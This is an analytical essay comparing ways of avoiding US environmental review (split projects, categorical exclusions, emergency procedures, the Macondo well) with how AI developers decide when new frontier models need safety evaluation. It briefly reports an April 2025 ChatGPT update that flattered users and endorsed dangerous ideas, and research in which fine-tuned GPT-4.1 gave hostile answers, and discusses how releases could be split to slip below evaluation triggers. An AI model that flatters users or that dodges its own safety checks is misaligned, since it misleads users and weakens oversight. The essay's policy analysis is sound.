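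Suppose a policy requires a full evaluation when a model has used at least four times as much training computation as an earlier one. After one full evaluation, a developer releases a series of models, each with 1.5 times the computation of the one before. If the developer must compare each model with its immediate predecessor, the ratio is always 1.5 and the policy never requires another evaluation. If it must compare each model with the last one that was fully evaluated, the ratios are 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and 5.1, and the fourth model triggers an evaluation under the same threshold. Even then, the developer can release three models without a full evaluation, the third with more than three times the computation of the last evaluated model.

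The existing rules and policies choose different triggers.

| Rule or policy | What triggers a new assessment or report | What the change is measured against |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Release of a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one | Criteria that each large developer sets and publishes |
| EU Code of Practice | A change that has "materially undermined" the case for accepting the model's risks; for a company's most capable models, generally also every six months | The justification in the current report |
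| Anthropic, October 2024 | A model that is "notably more capable": four times the effective computation, or six months of accumulated improvements | The last model that had a full assessment |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new or updated release with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not cover | The existing reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | First outside release of a new frontier model; later versions with meaningful new abilities or materially better performance | Left to judgment |

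"Effective" computation takes better training methods into account, so a company cannot ignore a gain because it came from software. Anthropic's 2024 policy used the version of the trigger that works in the example, measuring change since the last full assessment. Its six-month limit also covered improvements that used little computation. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with one built around risk reports every three to six months. A fixed date is harder to avoid by splitting, because it doesn't depend on how the developer divides its releases.

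OpenAI and Google DeepMind have replaced numerical triggers for new evaluations with their own judgment. In their first frameworks, OpenAI called for new evaluations whenever effective computation doubled, and Google DeepMind aimed to run them at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning. Under the 2025 versions, the need for new evaluations depends on whether a model's abilities have changed meaningfully. The Court of Justice's objection to Ireland's thresholds supports this approach, since a small change can be dangerous and a large one harmless. But each developer now judges its own product, and outsiders have no number with which to check that judgment.

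SB 53 deals with part of the problem. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by dividing one model's training into stages. The law is weaker on updates, because it requires a large developer to explain how it decides that a version is "substantially modified" but sets no minimum standard for what counts. A developer that compared each version only with the previous one would arguably comply if it said so.

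The European rules go further in two respects. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat whatever a company does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a new version number does not make it a new model. The Code of Practice lists added tools, further training and more computation at the time of use among the changes that can make a report out of date, and it expects the company to finish updating the report before putting a deliberate change of that kind on the market. Under the guidelines, another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. This threshold applies to each modifier separately, so several firms could each stay below it while building on one another's work.

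Releasing a model's weights for anyone to download resembles building the logging road in *Thomas v. Peterson*. Other people can then retrain the model and add tools, and the developer cannot take it back. But the developer can assess the release and some of those later steps together in advance. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and then tested the result.

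AI developers have sometimes reassessed a system that they could have presented as a minor change. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, it explained that the model was not "notably more capable" than Claude Opus 4, which had been through a full assessment three months earlier. Its policy therefore did not require a new assessment, but it ran a set of tests voluntarily. In July, OpenAI had published a separate system card for ChatGPT agent, which gave a model a browser and other tools, and had applied its stronger biological safeguards as a precaution. Developers have treated some other releases as outside a framework altogether, which is closer to a categorical exclusion.

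Small updates can also do harm that the original assessment did not cover. In April 2025 OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, including some dangerous to the user. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company had already updated the same model's personality several times over the previous year, and it later wrote that it had not announced this update because it had expected the change to be subtle. The update had passed OpenAI's tests, none of which measured flattery. Nothing suggests that OpenAI kept the change small to avoid a review.

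No public evidence shows a frontier developer deliberately dividing an upgrade to stay below a trigger, but the rules make it possible and it would be hard to detect. Frequent small releases have ordinary commercial reasons, as the pipeline company's upgrades may have had. The judges in *Delaware Riverkeeper* could work out how the four projects were connected from the applications, construction dates and pricing requests that the company had to file with FERC. AI companies announce release dates but seldom publish how much computation went into each version, so outsiders cannot calculate how much has been added since the last version that anyone fully tested.

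## Declaring a whole class of actions harmless

A sponsor that splits a project usually still needs a short study of each part. A categorical exclusion removes that requirement, because the agency has decided in advance that actions of that kind do not normally do significant harm. This can go wrong without any trickery if an unusually dangerous project fits the wording of a class that officials wrote with ordinary projects in mind.

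Most exclusions are sensible. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which speaks for small businesses inside the federal government, lists road repair, upkeep of walking trails, equipment upgrades and small pipeline or water projects among the actions that qualify. Officials would learn very little from studying each of these. In the count from the 2009 stimulus program, about 96 percent of reviews ended with an exclusion. If agencies had written an EA in each of those cases, they would have written about 26 more for every one they did write.

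The usual government-wide figure of 95 percent is less certain. The Council on Environmental Quality estimated it, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published it in 2014. The GAO noted then that most agencies did not keep count. Both figures predate the current campaign to use exclusions more often.

### How an agency writes and applies an exclusion

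*Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions* (Scarlett, 2026) sets out the current procedure. This guidance from the Council's chair, dated April 9, 2026, is only advisory and replaces a 2010 version.

An agency first compiles a written record to show that the class of actions normally has no significant effect. It can use earlier EAs that ended in findings of no significant impact, published research, the experience of its own staff, or another agency's similar exclusion. It then consults the Council, typically for 30 days, and publishes a notice. The agency should state the exclusion's limits, for example that a road must be less than a mile long.

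Scarlett interprets "normally" as "considerably more often than not". This tests frequency without considering how bad the exceptions are, so a class of actions would pass if 99 in 100 were harmless and the hundredth was a disaster. Agencies check for extraordinary circumstances each time they apply an exclusion, which is supposed to catch the hundredth. If an agency finds that significant harm is likely, it has to change the project or write an EA or an EIS.

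Both steps were stricter until April 2025. The Council's regulations required agencies to take public comments before creating an exclusion, and to provide for circumstances in which a normally excluded action "may have" a significant effect. The Council withdrew these rules with the rest of its regulations, and NEPA contains neither requirement. Comments are now optional unless another law requires them. Under Scarlett's guidance, agencies look for circumstances that make serious harm likely, not just possible. Even then, an agency may apply the exclusion if its own procedures allow this and it briefly records why it expects no significant harm. Some agencies' procedures still use the older "may have" wording.

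### The Macondo well

On April 20, 2010, an exploratory well called Macondo blew out under almost 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed eleven workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig, which BP was leasing. About 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped before crews capped the well in mid-July. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the Interior Department agency that regulated offshore drilling, had approved BP's exploration plan a year earlier under a categorical exclusion.

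Two official reviews reconstruct how that happened. The Council on Environmental Quality published *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies, Practices* (2010), and Alexander (2011) wrote *The 2010 Oil Spill* for the Congressional Research Service. MMS had studied drilling in the Gulf several times.

| Date | Decision | Review | What it contained about a large spill |
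|---|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | None; a general study of deepwater work | EA | Stopping a deepwater blowout could take 60 to 120 days; more research needed |
| April 2007 | National five-year leasing program | EIS | Assumed 1,500 barrels from a platform or 4,600 from a pipeline |
| April 2007 | Eleven lease sales in the western and central Gulf | EIS | Modeled a spill of 4,600 barrels |
| October 2007 | Lease Sale 206, which included BP's block | EA | Relied on the lease-sale EIS; found nothing new that was significant |
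| Spring 2009 | BP's exploration plan | Categorical exclusion | No analysis |
| May 2009 to April 2010 | Four drilling permits | Categorical exclusion | No analysis |

MMS approved the last of the four permits on April 15, 2010, the day BP applied for it and five days before the explosion.

Lawyers call this reliance on earlier, broader studies tiering. It is lawful and often useful because it avoids describing the same coastline in every review. But later reviews depend on the assumptions in the first studies, and MMS had based its spill sizes on spills that had occurred in US waters since 1964. That left out Ixtoc I, a Mexican well in the same gulf that blew out in 1979 and leaked 10,000 to 30,000 barrels a day for nine months. MMS described Ixtoc when discussing oil's effects on wildlife, but omitted it from the probabilities because it had happened outside US waters.

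According to Alexander, the lease-sale statement gave a more than 99 percent chance of a spill larger than 10,000 barrels over forty years. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) nevertheless modeled a spill of 4,600 barrels, the most likely size for a spill of more than 1,000 barrels. At the highest official estimate of 62,000 barrels a day, the Macondo well leaked 4,600 barrels in under two hours.

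MMS already had a much larger figure from BP's exploration plan, which gave a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day. One MMS office compared that figure with BP's plan for cleaning up a spill, but the staff doing the environmental review did not analyze it, and the Council on Environmental Quality found no mention of it in the NEPA documents. MMS had also warned in 2000 that repairs could be slow, but in 2007 it noted that most losses of well control lasted half a day and concluded that the effects on water quality would not be significant. Crews took about twelve weeks to cap Macondo, which was within the range MMS had given in 2000.

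The Council dates the exclusion, and a companion exclusion for drilling permits, to 1981 and 1986, while Alexander traces it to guidelines from 1978. It covered exploration plans in the central and western Gulf, except in places such as "relatively untested deepwater" or where a company would use "new or unusual technology". Companies had drilled at least 330 wells in more than 1,000 feet of water by 1986, and 3,754 by 2010, so MMS could plausibly argue that deepwater was no longer untested. But that growth also meant that the class now consisted largely of wells deeper and more complex than those drilled when the exclusion was written.

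Most of those wells caused no trouble. By MMS's own figures, there were seven blowouts for every 1,000 wells started, and only about a fifth of blowouts spilled any oil or drilling fluid. Deepwater drilling was therefore "normally" harmless by any definition, and almost all of the danger came from rare exceptions.

The offshore leasing law gave MMS 30 days to decide on an exploration plan. After the spill, the Interior Secretary asked Congress for 90, but the deadline is still 30. The deadline made a longer study difficult, but it does not fully explain the exclusion, because MMS wrote EAs under the same deadline for exploration plans outside the western and central Gulf. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit held that even an EA was not enough for one Arctic plan, which had followed a nearly identical chain of studies, though it withdrew that opinion after MMS rescinded its approval. The Council also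 pointed out that the 30 days begin only once the application is complete, which gives the agency some control over the timing.

Alexander's best argument is that review at Macondo became lighter as drilling approached, "the inverse result of what is supposed to happen". In the 1980s, courts had let the government leave very large spills out of its analysis when it sold leases, reasoning that a closer study would follow before anyone drilled. An exclusion is also supposed to rest on a finding that the actions have no significant effects, and an earlier study of those effects cannot replace that finding. No court ever ruled on whether MMS had used the exclusion lawfully, and the Council did not judge whether the individual studies were adequate. On the day the Council published its review, the Interior Department suspended the exclusion for plans that relied on a blowout preventer on the seabed.

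NEPA itself has provided for tiering since 2023. An agency may rely on a broad study for five years without further review, unless substantial new circumstances or information cast doubt on it. The agency may rely on it for longer if it re-examines the study's assumptions. MMS approved BP's plan two years after the 2007 statements, so the five-year limit would not have made anyone recheck the spill sizes. The old regulation on missing information required an EIS to cover even unlikely disasters when credible science supported the analysis, but it was rescinded with the other regulations in 2025.

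A fuller study would not necessarily have prevented the blowout. The presidential commission traced it to failures such as bad cement and a misread pressure test, which an environmental study would rarely examine. But a study that started from BP's own worst case might have made officials ask how anyone would stop a leak at that depth, and with what equipment.

### What courts have required

The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, has made most of the important law on exclusions. *California v. Norton* (2002) also involved MMS. The agency had suspended 36 oil leases off California, which kept them from expiring, and later defended the suspensions in court by citing a categorical exclusion. The judges found no record from the time of the decision that MMS had considered the exclusion or its exceptions. They held that an agency must document this when it acts, and must explain why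 an exception does not apply if there is substantial evidence that it might.

*Norton* is still good law in the Ninth Circuit, and is probably the most secure of the rulings described here. It fits a general principle of administrative law that judges assess an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. The recent changes to NEPA did not affect that principle. However, agencies do not always follow *Norton* closely. The Agriculture Department's 2026 regulations contain 48 exclusions that require a written record and 39 that do not, according to WilmerHale's *US Department of Agriculture Finalizes Updated NEPA Procedures* (2026). Officials who use one of the 39 save some paperwork, but may have little to show a judge if someone sues.

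*Sierra Club v. Bosworth* (2007) concerned how the Forest Service created an exclusion for projects that reduce wildfire risk by thinning up to 1,000 acres of forest or burning up to 4,500. The Ninth Circuit found that the Service had decided to create the exclusion before collecting the data meant to justify it, and had failed to consider the combined effects of all the excluded projects.

The ruling's requirement to collect evidence first should survive, since it follows from the ban on arbitrary decisions, but the duty to consider the total effect is not secure. That duty came from the Council's regulations, which defined an exclusion as a class of actions without significant effects "individually or cumulatively". Congress left those words out of the definition it added to NEPA in 2023, the regulations are no longer in force, and Scarlett does not ask agencies for a cumulative analysis.

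A later case shows why it can be worth challenging the exclusion itself. Courthouse News reports that the Ninth Circuit let the Forest Service use a timber and habitat exclusion for three forest projects because the exclusion's text "does not limit activities based on scale or acreage". But the court let the conservation groups continue with a separate claim that the exclusion had been unlawful from the start.

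In *Friends of the Inyo v. United States Forest Service* (Desai and Bumatay, 2024), the Forest Service had used two exclusions for one project. KORE Mining wanted to explore for minerals near Mammoth Lakes, California, by drilling holes up to 1,424 feet deep from twelve pads. In July 2020 the Service told the company that the project needed an EA. The company objected and asked for a faster timeline. In November the Service wrote that it was "trying to fit the project into a Categorical Exclusion", and the same day it chose one for mineral exploration lasting a year or less.

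Members of the public submitted more than 1,500 comments, including some pointing out that restoring the site would take up to three more years. The Service then added a second exclusion, for improving wildlife habitat, to cover the restoration. Judge Desai, writing for two of the three judges, held that drilling and restoration were a single action and that the Service's regulation did not allow it to combine two exclusions when neither covered the whole action. The court ordered the approval vacated. Judge Bumatay dissented, arguing that any error was harmless because the project would disturb less than an acre and nobody had identified a significant effect.

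This ruling now has little force for new projects because it interpreted a Forest Service regulation that the Agriculture Department rescinded in July 2025, as the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* records. The department's replacement rules became final in April 2026. Under Scarlett's guidance, agencies may combine exclusions if their own procedures allow it, they consider the project as a whole, and they record a single decision. Judge Bumatay's view of harmless error also looks stronger since *Seven County*, in which the Supreme Court told judges not to overturn an approval unless a better study might have changed it. The two judges in the majority still had good reason for concern, because the Service had first decided that the project needed a study and then looked for a way to avoid one.

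### More exclusions, and borrowed ones

The administration wants agencies to check whether an exclusion applies before they consider any other kind of review. The White House's *CEQ Issues Guidance on Categorical Exclusions* (2026) calls this a "CE-first" approach and defends it as a way of "focusing analysis on where it's truly needed". In extreme cases an exclusion can cut permitting from several years to a few weeks, according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Gives Agencies Playbook on Permitting Shortcuts* (2026).

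Since 2023 NEPA has also allowed an agency to borrow another's exclusion, provided it consults that agency, tells the public and documents the adoption. The Council now runs a searchable database of more than 2,000 exclusions from over 80 agencies. Scarlett warns agencies against requiring public comment on a borrowed exclusion, because she thinks this would frustrate Congress's wish to encourage borrowing. An agency may also keep using a borrowed exclusion after the original agency has narrowed or abolished it, "as long as the rationale supporting the categorical exclusion remains valid". That condition matters because the original agency usually has a reason for abandoning an exclusion, which may apply to the borrower too.

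The Department of Homeland Security adopted five exclusions from the Interior and Agriculture Departments and NASA in March 2026, according to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *NEPA — Department of Homeland Security*. In August it adopted fifteen more from the Energy Department, including ones for short access roads, support buildings and radio towers, as listed in the Department of Energy's *Department of Homeland Security Notice of Adoption of Multiple DOE CXs* (2026). Most of these sound routine, but a short access road through a wetland on the border may differ from one inside a fenced laboratory, and only the check for extraordinary circumstances would catch the difference.

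On November 18, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security published draft procedures under which its staff would consider an exclusion first, and it expects to use exclusions more often as a result (Greene 2026, *DHS NEPA Procedures*). In June, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed using exclusions more widely (Johansson 2026, *Proposed NEPA Revisions Draw Divided Responses*). Neither proposal was known to be final at the end of November. The permitting bill that the Senate passed in November had, as introduced, a section on agencies' use of one another's exclusions.

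One new exclusion again covers exploratory oil drilling. The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Procedures* (2026), a notice scheduled for publication on October 9, excludes winter seismic surveys, drilling permits and rights of way in the National Petroleum Reserve in Alaska. The department reviewed 28 years of such projects and found 47 EAs, none of which had predicted significant new effects. It reports that checks after the work confirmed those predictions. The department has much better evidence for its exclusion than the Forest Service had in *Bosworth*. Drilling from ice pads on frozen ground also differs from drilling in a mile of water.

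The evidence that ordinary operations are harmless is still stronger than the evidence against a rare accident. If each of the 47 EAs represents one project and none had a serious accident, the accident rate could be as high as 6 percent per project, with 95 percent confidence. Experience from other oil fields would lower that limit considerably. News From The States reports that Rosemary Ahtuangaruak, who leads a Native organization on Alaska's North Slope, objected in August that the government had not consulted the communities that would live with the results. Her organization had previously worked directly with officials to prevent the worst effects.

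### "Not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14, 2025, without a system card. A company spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would therefore not get one. The model was a clear advance in some respects, solving about 55 percent of the problems in a standard test of software repair, compared with 33 percent for GPT-4o, the company's main general model at the time.

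OpenAI gave fuller reasons in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and was not more intelligent than o3, a stronger model that OpenAI had assessed. The company also published some safety results for GPT-4.1 that month. Developers have practical reasons for treating weaker models this way. Carefully evaluating a model that adds little can take specialists weeks that they could otherwise spend on the most capable one. The White House makes the same argument for exclusions.

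Heidecke's argument is a form of tiering, and in one respect it is sounder than MMS's. MMS approved the Macondo well based on studies of spills far smaller than the well could cause. A developer that relies on tests of a stronger model starts from the more dangerous case. If o3 could not help a novice make a biological weapon, a weaker model of a similar kind probably could not either.

However, a weaker model can still behave worse than a stronger one. In April 2025 the AI researcher Owain Evans reported that, after both models were further trained on insecure computer code, GPT-4.1 gave hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions substantially more often than GPT-4o. The experiment was artificial, but it measured something that a ranking by intelligence would miss. Also, if evaluators underestimated o3 because they prompted it badly, that mistake carries over to every model cleared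 by comparison with o3, just as the 4,600-barrel figure carried over to each document in the Macondo chain.

Outsiders also could not check the argument when OpenAI released GPT-4.1, because the system card for o3 came out two days later, on April 16, and OpenAI had not published a definition of the class. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, although it had published a full one for GPT-4.5 in February. The first version of that card also stated that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model", a line the company soon removed.

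### The European provision for similar models

The EU's Code of Practice contains a written version of the same idea. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the full risk assessment. It makes this judgment separately for each type of risk, and the model must meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
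- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, behavior, tools or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

The main benefit to the developer is not having to bring in independent external evaluators for that risk. The developer must still do its own assessment of the model and explain to the AI Office why the exemption applies.

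These conditions closely match the parts of a well-drafted categorical exclusion. The benchmarks limit the class, and the third condition works like a check for extraordinary circumstances. The explanation to the AI Office is the kind of written finding that *Norton* required. The Code is stricter than American practice in at least one respect. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another suitable one or meet the full requirements, whereas an American agency may keep using a borrowed exclusion after the original agency has dropped it.

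GPT-4.1 would have had trouble meeting the second condition if OpenAI had compared it with GPT-4o, given the difference in programming scores, but less trouble if OpenAI had compared it with o3. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the reference model, which the developer chooses. The quick benchmarks are also a weak point, because they measure only abilities that somebody has already thought to test.

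### Models below the line

Computation thresholds also work as exclusions. When legislators apply a duty only to models trained with more than 10^25 or 10^26 operations, they treat all smaller models as normally harmless. They have good reasons to do this, since a developer can estimate the computation before training starts, the number is fairly hard to manipulate, and the rule spares universities and small companies an expensive process.

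But some capable models fall below the line. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had built it on a model that used 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Engineers usually estimate six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

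That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The further training that turned this model into R1 added comparatively little compute.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as technology changes, much as the Gulf exclusion did when drilling moved into deeper water. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in a little over two years. New models with that ability would then be exempt in California, and soon afterwards they would fall below the European threshold too.

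The European law allows exceptions in both directions. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities or reach, the equivalent of finding extraordinary circumstances. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is unusually harmless, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. California's SB 53 has no procedure for covering an individual model below 10^26. Instead, by January 2027 and each year after that, a state department must recommend whether legislators should update the definition.

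### Who writes the exclusion

| Exclusion | Who defines the class? | What can bring a case back for full assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| NEPA categorical exclusion | A public agency, with a published notice; comments optional since 2025 | Extraordinary circumstances, or a lawsuit |
| OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4.1 | The developer, without a published definition | The developer's own judgment |
| "Similarly safe" models under the EU Code | Independent experts wrote the conditions; the developer applies them | A failed condition, or a reference model that loses its status |
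| EU threshold of 10^25 | Legislators; the Commission can adjust it | Designation by the Commission |
| California threshold of 10^26 | Legislators | Nothing for an individual model; only a change in the law |

Even after the cuts of 2025 and 2026, an American agency must tell the public that an exclusion exists and should be able to show evidence for it. Outsiders can then argue that the class is too broad, as the Sierra Club did in *Bosworth*, or that a project does not belong in it, as the groups opposing KORE's drilling did. Nobody could make either argument about GPT-4.1 before its release, because OpenAI had not written down what a frontier model was or why GPT-4.1 was not one.

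A written explanation would not have been much of a burden for OpenAI. Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 4.1 four months later. Anthropic was applying a policy it had written itself, but readers could at least compare the explanation with the policy.

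## Using an emergency to shorten or waive the assessment

An agency that invokes an emergency may admit that the action could do serious damage but argue that there is no time to study it first, whereas an agency that applies a categorical exclusion claims that the action is normally harmless. The emergency argument is often right after a flood or a wildfire, because waiting for the study would do more harm than skipping it. It is weaker for a mine that will take months to open and then run for years. It therefore matters a lot who may declare the emergency, what they have to show, and when the special treatment ends.

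### Waived, rearranged or compressed

Congress can let an official waive an assessment outright, as it has for barriers on the US border. Under the REAL ID Act of 2005, the Secretary of Homeland Security may waive any legal requirement if the Secretary alone judges this necessary to build the barriers and their roads quickly. The Secretary must publish a notice but need not declare an emergency. Opponents have 60 days to sue, may raise only constitutional objections, and can appeal only to the Supreme Court, which may decline to hear the case.

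In 2008 Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff waived more than 30 laws, including NEPA, for about 470 miles of border. In October 2023 his successor Alejandro Mayorkas waived 26 laws for barriers in one Texas county, although President Biden had promised to build no more wall. This waiver power is still in force, and the current administration has used it repeatedly. These cases are easy to recognize because Congress openly allowed the Secretary to build without a study.

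Kranz (2026) points out in *One year of Trump's "Energy Emergency" in Context and in Court* that NEPA contains no emergency clause, so an agency cannot excuse itself from the law. From 1978, the regulations of the Council on Environmental Quality allowed an agency that had to act before it could finish an EIS to agree on "alternative arrangements" with the Council. These arrangements were limited to what was needed to control the immediate impacts of the emergency. The Council withdrew this rule with its other regulations in April 2025. The Interior Department kept its own version when it rescinded most of its NEPA procedures that July.

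Interior's rule lets officials act without preparing any document when they urgently need to prevent harm to life, property or important natural or cultural resources. If there is no time for a normal study of further steps in the same emergency, they may use alternative arrangements. The Council must approve those arrangements first if the steps could have significant effects.

Agencies have used emergency procedures to fight fires, deal with oil spills and contain disease. Interior's Bureau of Land Management once used them to round up horses after a wildfire destroyed their habitat. Columbia Law School's *Interior Clears a Path for Fossil Fuel Development without Environmental Review* counts only two earlier cases that concerned an economic crisis. Each addressed a single local problem. In 1980 officials cleared land in Detroit to keep a General Motors plant from leaving the city, and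 in 1990 they sprayed pesticide over Los Angeles to stop a fruit fly that did $800 million of damage to California's farms.

An agency can also produce every document but spend less time on them. The 2023 amendments to NEPA set maximum times for a study but no minimum. Speed alone therefore doesn't violate the statute, so a challenger has to show that the agency left out something it needed to consider.

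### What the Supreme Court left open in 2008

*Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) raised the question of what counts as an emergency under NEPA, but the Supreme Court decided the case on other grounds. The Navy had planned fourteen large training exercises off Southern California between February 2007 and January 2009, using a type of sonar that can injure whales. It wrote an EA, found no significant impact and went ahead. A district judge concluded that the Navy probably needed an EIS. In January 2008 she let the training continue under restrictions, including a requirement that ships switch off the sonar if a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards.

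The Navy then turned to the Council on Environmental Quality. Within two weeks of the judge's order, the Council found emergency circumstances and approved alternative arrangements that would have let the Navy train without the restrictions it opposed. The judge rejected this, reasoning that the Navy had created the emergency itself by failing to prepare a proper study in time. The Ninth Circuit agreed that the exercises did not look like an emergency. Kranz notes that the court contrasted these long-planned exercises with the government's immediate response to Hurricane Katrina.

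The Supreme Court lifted the two restrictions the Navy was still contesting. Chief Justice Roberts held that the public interest in realistic training clearly outweighed the harm to the plaintiffs, and that this was enough to decide the case. He did not rule whether the Council had acted lawfully. Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Souter, argued in dissent that the Council had no authority to release an agency from a duty that Congress had imposed. The Navy planned to finish its EIS in January 2009, when the exercises that the EIS was supposed to inform would be over.

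The question is still unsettled. Justice Ginsburg's objection looks stronger now that the Council doubts whether it can bind other agencies, but it would apply most directly to an agency that skipped the EIS. The Interior Department still produces a document called an EIS.

### The energy emergency

On January 20, 2025, President Trump declared a national energy emergency, citing high prices, inadequate supply and the coming demand from new technology. He used the National Emergencies Act, which does not define an emergency or require any findings. A declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end it sooner, but in practice needs a two-thirds majority because the president can veto the resolution. The order told agencies to use whatever lawful emergency powers they had to speed up energy projects. Its definition of energy covers oil, gas, coal, uranium, hydropower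 and geothermal power, but leaves out wind, solar and batteries.

The Department of the Interior (2025) announced its emergency procedures on April 23. It would finish an environmental assessment in about 14 days and an environmental impact statement in about 28 days, instead of the usual two years. "The United States cannot afford to wait," said Interior Secretary Doug Burgum. Tribes and preservation officials would get seven days to comment on threats to historic places. The public gets ten days to comment when Interior prepares an impact statement but does not see a draft, according to Columbia Law School.

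The fast review applies only if the company seeking approval requests it in writing. Critics see this as a sign that the emergency is not real, since a government facing a dangerous shortage would be unlikely to let each company decide whether to hurry. A cautious company might prefer the slower review because a thin study may be easier to overturn in court. The procedure therefore serves the applicant's schedule, whether or not it helps the country's energy supply.

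Kranz describes three early uses.

| Project | Review | Part played by the public and tribes | What Interior approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velvet-Wood uranium and vanadium mine, Utah | EA, finished 11 days after the Bureau of Land Management announced the fast procedure for it, May 2025 | No public comment; tribes had one week | Reopening and expanding a mine that had been inactive since 1988 |
| Wildcat oil-loading terminal, Utah | EA, July 2025 | No draft and no comment period; tribal consultation still "ongoing" on the day of approval | An increase from 20,000 to 100,000 barrels a day |
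| Black Butte coal mine, Wyoming | EIS in 28 days, September 2025 | Comments on the scope of the study, before any analysis existed | More than 9 million tons of federal coal, with production through 2039 |

These projects could do little about a shortage in 2025. The owner of Velvet-Wood bought the mine in 2015 but had no firm plans to reopen it until 2025. Construction began around the start of November, more than five months after the 11-day review. The coal from Black Butte will take many months or years to reach a power station, and the mine should then produce coal for longer than most emergencies last. In the Velvet-Wood EA, Interior recorded the tribes' concerns about water contamination and the transport of uranium, but did not explain how it had responded to them.

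Interior's own rule covers only actions that respond to an emergency's immediate impacts. The government's best argument is that energy projects take years to build, so the only way to prevent a shortage in 2030 is to approve them now, but that is an argument for faster permits in general. The Council's guidance had already listed economic crises among the possible emergencies in 2024, before this administration took office. The government also worked against its stated aim in December 2025, when it halted five large wind projects off the East Coast, some of which could have supplied power sooner than a new mine.

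When Kranz wrote in January 2026, no court had ruled on Interior's fast reviews. Challengers have arguments that don't require a judge to decide whether the country is short of energy. They can argue that a project doesn't meet the rule's conditions, or that the study ignored something important. They might also argue that the emergency is a pretext. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the government's stated reason appeared contrived, and that decision still stands.

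Fifteen states brought a broader challenge in May 2025, suing over the declaration itself and over the emergency procedures of the Army Corps of Engineers and the Advisory Council on Historic Preservation, according to The Climate Litigation Database's *Washington v. Trump*. They argue that the order contradicts itself by declaring energy scarce while proposing to export it. In March 2026, the government asked the court to dismiss the case. Oregon Department of Justice's *Energy Emergency Executive Order* lists that request as fully briefed and awaiting a decision, and no ruling had been found by early December.

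### The power line in the Sandhills

A federal judge in Colorado has examined the energy emergency as it applied to a single project, though under historic-preservation law, not NEPA. *Oregon-California Trails Association v. Hogan* concerns a 226-mile, $835 million power line through the Nebraska Sandhills, grass-covered dunes with many tribal sites and the remains of pioneer trails. A regional grid organization identified the need for the line in 2012. The Nebraska Public Power District, which wants to build it, applied for a federal permit because the work would harm an endangered beetle. In 2020 another judge canceled part of the first permit, and the Fish and Wildlife Service had to start again.

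Before it could issue a new permit, the Service had to identify historic places along the route and consult tribes and other interested groups about avoiding damage to those places. It began in 2023 and had not finished when the President declared the emergency. The Advisory Council on Historic Preservation then advised agencies that they could use its emergency rule, which gives tribes and officials seven days to comment if a project is "an essential and immediate response" to a declared emergency.

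The normal consultation continued for seven months after the declaration. On August 22, 2025, the utility asked to switch to the emergency procedure. The Service took 144 days to agree, although the request was based on urgency. It ended the consultation in January 2026 and issued the permit on February 10. The trails association, two other nonprofit groups, the Rosebud Sioux Tribe and two landowning companies sued in March.

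In the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order on Petitioners’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued on June 8, Judge Nina Wang declined to decide whether the energy emergency the President had declared was real. Courts treat that as a political question, and she knew of no case in which a judge had reviewed the merits of such a declaration. The challengers argued that the emergency rule also required an imminent threat to life or property, but she held that the President's declaration was enough.

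She also rejected their argument about the time limit. The rule normally covers only projects that start within 30 days of the declaration, but agencies may ask the Advisory Council for more time. The Council had extended the period for every project that responds to the energy emergency, for as long as the emergency lasts, and the President decides when it ends. Judge Wang found nothing in the rule to prevent this extension.

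The government lost on a narrower point. In its five-page approval letter, the Service never discussed whether the power line was an essential and immediate response to the emergency, which was a condition of the rule it applied. Judge Wang held that this was probably arbitrary, and so probably violated both the general law on agency decisions and the preservation rules. The utility submitted its own evidence of urgency, but she looked for the explanation in the Service's letter and found none. The utility had also conceded that its temporary measures had met demand so far.

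The order blocks the approval and the permit but does not forbid construction. Federal preservation law applied only because the utility had sought the permit, and the challengers had not shown why a defective permit should stop the whole line. The judge declined to predict what might happen to the utility if it built without a permit.

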